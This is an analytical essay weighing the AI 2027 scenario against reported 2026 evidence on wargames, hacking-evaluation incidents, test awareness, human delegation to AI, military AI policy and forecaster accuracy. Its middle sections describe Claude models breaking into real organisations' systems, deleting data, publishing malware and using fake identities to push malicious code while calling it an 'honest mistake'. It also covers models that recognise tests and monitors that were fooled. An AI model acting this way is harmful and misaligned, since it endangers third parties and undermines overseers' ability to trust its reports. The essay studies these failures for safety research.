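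The failed audits suggest that AI 2027 is right to distrust OpenBrain's method of patching one bad behaviour at a time. But the advice result suggests that developers have a better method, which the scenario's account of how training goes wrong barely covers. It is uncertain how widely that method would work, because carrying a lesson from giving advice to a staged dilemma is a fairly short step, whereas Agent-4's training consists mostly of long research tasks that other AI systems grade.

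### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The scenarios also have AI systems influencing decisions about war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model chose from moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

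In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or chose to meet its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing.

These results are less alarming than they sound. The models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and the ladder presented nuclear use as one more rung. Random accidents in the game could also make a move more severe than the player intended. Payne did not run the same games with human players for comparison, and 21 games among three models is a small sample.

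I find the effect of deadlines more informative, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the game was.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end on a fixed turn. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. In AI 2027, generals take humans out of military decisions because they fear having too little time, and this model was most aggressive under time pressure.

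Payne's models escalated because they were trying to win for the countries they were assigned. Agent-5 promotes an arms race for its own benefit, and no model in the games did anything similar.

### Four break-ins during hacking exercises

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic published it on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

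All four cases came from hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each exercise gave the model a fictional story, a target machine and a piece of secret data to retrieve. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the environment. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as testers normally do. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

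The table also includes a fifth case, from a British government test in July.

| Model | Instructions | What it did | Concealment | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Fictional target, no internet access | Tried to abandon the task, couldn't, and broke into outside systems | None found | Preliminary: no worse than the other three |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Same | Attacked a real company that shared its target's name, copied user data and deleted records | None found | Reckless: it never checked whether it had permission |
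| Internal research model | Same | Broke into strangers' systems after its target went offline, then stopped | None found | Biased reasoning, but some concern for real effects |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | None found | The most worrying of the four |
| Claude Mythos 5 (British test) | Simulated target, internet access allowed | Submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake identities to get it approved | Deceived the people it dealt with | Severe dishonesty in pursuit of the task |

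### What Mythos 5 believed

Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing malicious software in a public library that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that inspect new software. One of the systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database. The library removed the software within an hour.

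Throughout the run, the model wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic more or less accepted this and described the cases as closer to operational failures. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive admitted that the company could have handled the matter better.

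By September, Anthropic had changed its view after a series of experiments. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only 1 in 100 of its actions. It could therefore identify the signs when shown them separately, but rarely did so while working on the task.

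The researchers then rewound the run to just before the model committed to its plan, added more signs that the internet was real, and replayed it. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An unmistakable notice that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from using that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

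A reminder to leave other systems alone also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since then, and in none without a reminder. If instructions weaken this quickly, a rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour job may do little.

Some of the model's answers also hint that it was not being candid. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it might be affecting real systems, it admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

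Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its surroundings were simulated. At 19% of those points, tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs of "this is real". These tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

The internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours, halfway through the run. While searching for the machine, the model found the internet and spent a long time testing whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. Fresh copies of the model classified 66% of the same evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model during the run.

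The model then attacked neighbouring systems, until it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of a conscience. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is right.

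When Anthropic added an instruction that let the same model end a broken exercise without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task before it broke into anything. Some of this conduct therefore came from tests that gave models no acceptable way to give up, which is fairly easy to fix.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real, but acted as if it had permission because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A human contractor who made this mistake would be in serious trouble, but we would be more likely to consider him careless than treacherous.

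### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a worse experience between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see how much the models could do. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary before.

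In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is less reliable than it appears because the runs could affect each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

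In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a public software project that it thought its target relied on, without properly checking that it did. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake". It pretended to fix the code while trying to put the malicious part back, and continued until it had used up its token allowance.

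The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

Faulty instructions explain some of the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the intended solution, so the model had no legitimate way to succeed. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven out of ten such runs. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

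AISI replayed the scenario and published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when it was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. XenoSpectrum adds that the model attacked less often if it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had started.

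In Anthropic's replays, an unmistakable notice that the target was real stopped the attack. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 about a real victim made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that it thought everything was simulated. The replays differed in many ways, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they suggest that the model's beliefs about its surroundings explain only part of what it did.

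Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic considers the incident about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier case. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and says it is still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### How close this comes to Agent-4

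All the models in these cases were trying to finish the exercise they had been given. Unlike Agent-4, none of them worked secretly towards aims of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. The British case involved some cooperation between agents and a great deal of deception, but the agents were still trying to solve AISI's puzzle.

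The incidents are slight evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 is a patient schemer. An AI that wanted to gain its developer's trust and use it later would be foolish to attack strangers during a test that recorded everything it did. This argument does not apply to newer models that behave well.

The cases fit AI 2027's account of the earlier stages much better. AI 2027 suggests that a model might keep its idea of honesty but set it aside whenever honesty gets in the way of finishing a task. That fairly describes what Mythos 5 did to the maintainer, though its conduct seems more serious than Agent-3's white lies in the scenario.

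The scenario's claim that the habit comes from long training that rewards success has less support. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find a single cause. It found examples of such reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, as they probably would have if training had directly rewarded them. Adding more alignment exercises made biased reasoning rarer.

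A model can fool its overseers without intending to. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this behaviour. Mythos 5, which was sincere but biased, defeated the first type of monitor, a safeguard that Agent-4 defeats on purpose in the scenario.

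AISI has also tested directly whether models sabotage safety research, as Agent-4 does. Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not seem to do either. The results therefore show no steady trend, and AISI warns that it tested only a limited number of situations.

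### Models that suspect a test

Newer models took harmful actions less often when researchers recreated the break-ins. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested.

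Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the models behaved carefully. Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may be part of the reason, and it has evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning. AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised they were being tested. Both explanations could be true, and neither organisation can cleanly separate the two effects.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

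A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, meaning that it misbehaves in half of all test situations when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If a bad model never suspected a test, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 situations without misbehaving, so 20 clean results would practically rule out that the model is bad. If a bad model suspects a test 96% of the time, it misbehaves in only 2% of situations (0.04 × 0.5) and has a 67% chance of a clean record (0.98²⁰). The same 20 results should then lower the probability that the model is bad only from 10% to about 7%.

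The real figure may be less alarming than this. A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, let alone changed its behaviour. Even a perfectly honest model would notice that many tests look artificial. But outsiders can't tell whether a model that notices tests is honest.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it stated that it was in a test, perhaps because it recognised a test of its morals. But suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the recreated break-ins, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so nobody would get hurt. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger, while a clean score on the blackmail test may understate it. Anthropic is cautious about applying either kind of result to the real world, and says that its pre-release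 tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious.

Real incidents avoid some of these difficulties because the systems and people involved were real, whether or not the models identified them as real. But there are few such incidents, and they all happened in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off. They can show that a model is able to behave this way under those conditions, but not how often it would do so while answering a company's email.

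### METR's judgement of the risk

After the first incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a series of claims. It says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

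Agent-4 would be an example of this. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends more on not having built such a model than on being able to stop one. Part of the evidence that it hasn't built one comes from behavioural tests, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

Three METR researchers examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples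 that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Jurkovic had been one of the two main forecasters for AI 2027's timelines supplement, so he was already familiar with the idea that AI might turn out misaligned. This background makes the group's judgement that the risk was low more credible.

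Their reason for thinking so won't hold indefinitely, however. If the models of July 2026 were safe mainly because they couldn't do enough damage, any gain in ability that better alignment or safeguards don't offset will make their successors less safe. AI 2027 forecasts rapid gains in ability, and METR's own measurements of Anthropic's progress give that forecast some support.

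## How much authority people give AI systems

An AI system that behaves badly can do little harm unless it has access to something important, either because people gave it access or because it broke in. AI 2027's race ending depends on people giving access freely. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice, approve almost everything it asks to do by mid-2028, and take humans out of military decisions. No real system has had a role like that, so the evidence comes from more limited uses, such as programmers supervising coding agents and doctors reading scans with an AI's advice, and from the rules that armed forces and AI companies have written.

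### Programmers and their agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. In the table, a turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

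| Measure | New users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Customers' agents: actions with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Experienced users approve more and also interrupt more. Anthropic thinks they stop checking each step and instead watch the work, ready to step in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who distrust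 the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't necessarily make oversight stricter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They have then handed the decision to the AI without changing any setting, much as the officials in the AI 2027 scenario have by 2028.

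The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that trust and more ambitious projects explain part of it. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The company sells the agent and would gain if people gave the agent more autonomy, but its finding is still evidence against the idea that people delegate whatever an AI can do.

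Anthropic's staff seem to have become more willing to delegate work to Claude. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. AI 2027 predicts a similar shift at OpenBrain, its fictional AI company.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions taken by agents that Anthropic's customers built. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If people were involved in those as often as in the rest, more than 2,000 happened without human involvement, though people may well check irreversible actions more carefully. All these figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards.

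Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Agents had much less independence in some of the tasks where a mistake could hurt someone. On a ten-point scale, agents retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and those moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9, compared with 7.7 for agents trading cryptocurrency. The riskiest group on Anthropic's list, which involved stealing access keys, scored 8.0, but Anthropic believes many such cases were tests.

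Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is useful when the agent is honest, but it would not have helped OpenBrain much, because Agent-4 had no reason to ask about the work it was hiding.

The data end in early 2026, and coding agents have spread since then. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Even if each user's habits stayed the same, people would now be delegating many more decisions in total.

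### Whether people overrule bad advice

Usage data can't show how often people catch a bad recommendation, because nobody has marked which recommendations were bad. Experimenters can measure this by planting bad recommendations themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

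| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI gives the wrong grade to 50 scans out of 1,000. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would get about 23 of the 50 right and an inexperienced one about 10. A hospital could require a doctor's signature on every scan and still let through more than half of the AI's mistakes.

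The experiment was small, and the supposed AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Every scan came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how the radiologists would have done without one. The run of correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged them to trust the rest. If so, the study is more relevant to AI 2027, where Agent-5 does apparently good work for months before officials rely on it.

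People don't always defer to machines, though. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated military task, with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary adults rather than officers, but the result suggests that a short training course could make officials trust AI more without improving their judgement.

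Neither experiment found that people almost always accept advice, as they do in AI 2027. But the radiologists could look at the scan themselves, while the scenario's committee gets most of its information from the system it is supposed to judge. That should make bad advice much harder to catch. On the other hand, politicians, unlike radiologists in an experiment, have rivals who want to expose their bad decisions.

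### What American military policy allows

American policy allows for different degrees of human control over autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each attack. AI 2027 simplifies this when it describes generals taking humans "out of the loop", as if there were one loop and one moment of leaving it.

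A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces can use it. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions.

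A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It objects to the term "loop" because the word implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. On this view, human judgement matters most when someone authorises force, before the weapon is launched. The commentary also argues that the US needs autonomous weapons because it might have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. This pressure differs from the one in AI 2027, where commanders fear that people will be too slow, and it exists even if AI never becomes superhuman.

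Authorising force in advance is reasonable when a commander knows roughly what the weapon will do. It is less reassuring when an AI chooses its own methods over many hours, as the models did in the hacking exercises. The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations or to systems that aren't weapons. An AI that only advised a general would apparently fall outside it, although Agent-5 gains most of its power by giving advice.

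In June 2026 the president ordered faster adoption of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Defense Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action. A system could meet that standard without anyone approving its individual choices.

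Congress has been working on tighter wording. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, manual control as a fallback, and records of how it chose its targets. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, so a person could make the final decision from options that an AI had picked. It also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and would assign checks of the systems to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds.

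The Pentagon is also building a headquarters for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, though creating it requires legislation. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

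The date is close to the one in AI 2027, where generals remove humans from military decisions in 2028. This should not count as a successful prediction, because the command's mission is mainly to get large numbers of cheap unmanned vehicles into use, and people can fly a drone by remote control. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Until people agree on a definition, graders could dispute whether the scenario's prediction came true.

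### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest refusal to delegate authority to AI came from Anthropic. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow its models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic, which had already permitted offensive cyber operations, dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

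Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it given the consequences of a mistake. This kind of refusal may not last, because a better model would weaken the argument. Its objection to surveillance was partly that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, a problem that a better model would make worse.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later, after Anthropic refused again, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

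Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic. In August the district court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but confirmed that the Department of War can choose its own suppliers. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under a different law. Morse (2026) reports that the judges split 2–1 and expects the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

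The dispute was about who decides how much to delegate. The department's demand to decide for itself how to use Claude doesn't prove that it planned to let Claude choose targets. But Anthropic could not have stopped it from doing so, because the restrictions existed only in a contract and the company couldn't directly see how the department used its models. NSPM-11 has since made it harder for suppliers to refuse such demands. It tells agencies to make sure that no supplier can block the use of an AI system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider the memo a response to the Anthropic case.

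This supports one part of AI 2027's reasoning, that competition discourages caution, because a company that refuses can lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. But the refusal also had some effect. Hegseth himself said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

### Leaving gaps for the model to fill

People can also delegate by giving an AI fewer instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, used to centre on a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Chain of Command. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation,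 honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The basic requirement is that models be faithful to human intent. They should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

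In the British government's hacking exercise, the testers left out a rule they hadn't known they needed. That is a good argument for this approach, because nobody can write down every such rule in advance. But Claude Mythos 5 used the gap to deceive people, which is an argument against it. So the approach depends on whether training can produce good judgement. Anthropic's success in teaching a model to advise on ethical dilemmas is encouraging, but far from enough to settle that.

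Under the new Spec, the model makes more of the choices that a user's vague order leaves open. Developers and users still decide what the model has access to, so the Spec does not by itself let it spend money or fire a weapon. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Spec is vague about who commands the AI, and people fight over that question.

The Spec can restrict people as well as models. In the March text, OpenAI committed never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately make the model less objective. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government does something very similar to what OpenAI ruled out, releasing a model with secret orders to improve the public's opinion of AI. A written promise makes such instructions harder to excuse, but outsiders would still need some way to discover them.

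### Which account fits best

The law places some limits on delegation to AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and disregard or reverse their output, and it lists over-reliance as a risk they should guard against. The mammography results suggest that being able to reverse an AI's output achieves little unless the overseer has the skill and time to do so. The Act exempts military uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

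Public opinion is a weaker limit on how much authority people give AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. People can dislike the pace of AI development and still turn to AI for political information, so a hostile public wouldn't necessarily refuse to rely on a system like Agent-5.

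Some officials want limits too. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, by the advocacy group ARI, notes that Vice President Vance has called for safeguards on autonomous weapons, although the administration he serves in is speeding up military AI.

So far, the evidence fits *AI as Normal Technology* best. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep the consequential decisions and spend more of their time supervising AI, and experienced Claude Code users seem to be doing roughly that. People have been slower to delegate to AI than its capabilities would allow. *AI 2027* better predicted the direction of change, especially inside AI companies, and how governments treat a supplier that refuses them. Its claim that officials will approve almost everything remains untested.

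Hardly any of the data concern decisions that could kill many people or change who holds power. Half of the measured agent actions were software work, and the experiments used planted errors with no patients or aircraft at risk. The nearest real case is the 2026 conflict with Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the American military confirmed using such tools and said that humans made the final calls. The military's statement did not include how often commanders rejected a recommendation or how long they had to consider it, so they could have studied each target for an hour or approved every one in ten seconds.

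## The track record of AI and technology forecasters

Nobody has built general AI yet, so researchers can't check who best predicted its date. But they can score forecasters' answers to many smaller questions about AI. It is harder to say how far a good score on a question about next year justifies trusting the same person's forecast for 2040.

### Scoring a probability and scoring a story

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

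In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict things, asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. They were members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. The most confident quarter of the experts gave 81% or more by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. Forecasters at those two levels would therefore score:

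- 81%: (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04
- 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

One event is weak evidence about who forecasts better, since a person who expects AI to succeed at everything would also have done well here. Over many questions, though, the score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p.

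A scenario can't get a Brier score because it doesn't attach a probability to each event. A grader could treat every event in AI 2027 as a prediction made with certainty, but that would penalize the authors for writing a scenario. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% gets an average Brier score of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% gets 0.40 (lower is better). AI 2027 also includes events that its authors thought much less likely than 60%.

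The events also depend on each other. If Agent-3 arrived a year late, nearly everything after it would be late, and a grader who counted fifty late events as fifty mistakes would mostly be counting the same mistake repeatedly. Measuring the scenario's pace, as its authors do, avoids some of this repeated counting, but it doesn't produce a score comparable to another forecaster's.

The authors' separate probabilities are easier to score. In November 2026, they gave chances of 35–65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before the start of 2028, when anyone will be able to score those forecasts. That will be only one event, so the best available evidence is how people like them have done on other questions.

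### Forecasts for 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people forecast the year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The forecasters were roughly the kind of people likely to read AI 2027. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

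| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
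| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was about right on the five benchmarks. It was too high for SWE-bench and too low for Cybench and OSWorld, so the errors were not all in the same direction. Some forecasters guessed low on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking.

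The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. AI 2027's revenue forecast for the leading company was much closer, though it was made with a few months' more information than the survey respondents had.

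Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 78% of the 906 valid ranges did, which is close to perfect calibration, but the ranges cover only seven outcomes. People who read the same news also tend to make similar errors, as they did about revenue, so the same crowd could look badly calibrated in a year with different surprises.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but these results don't suggest that being right about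 benchmarks helped participants predict the risk ratings.

Several people who worked on AI 2027 took part. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Thomas Larsen came 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, and that their colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th. These are good results, though the list includes only staff who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Larsen and Kokotajlo's weakest result relative to other participants was on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

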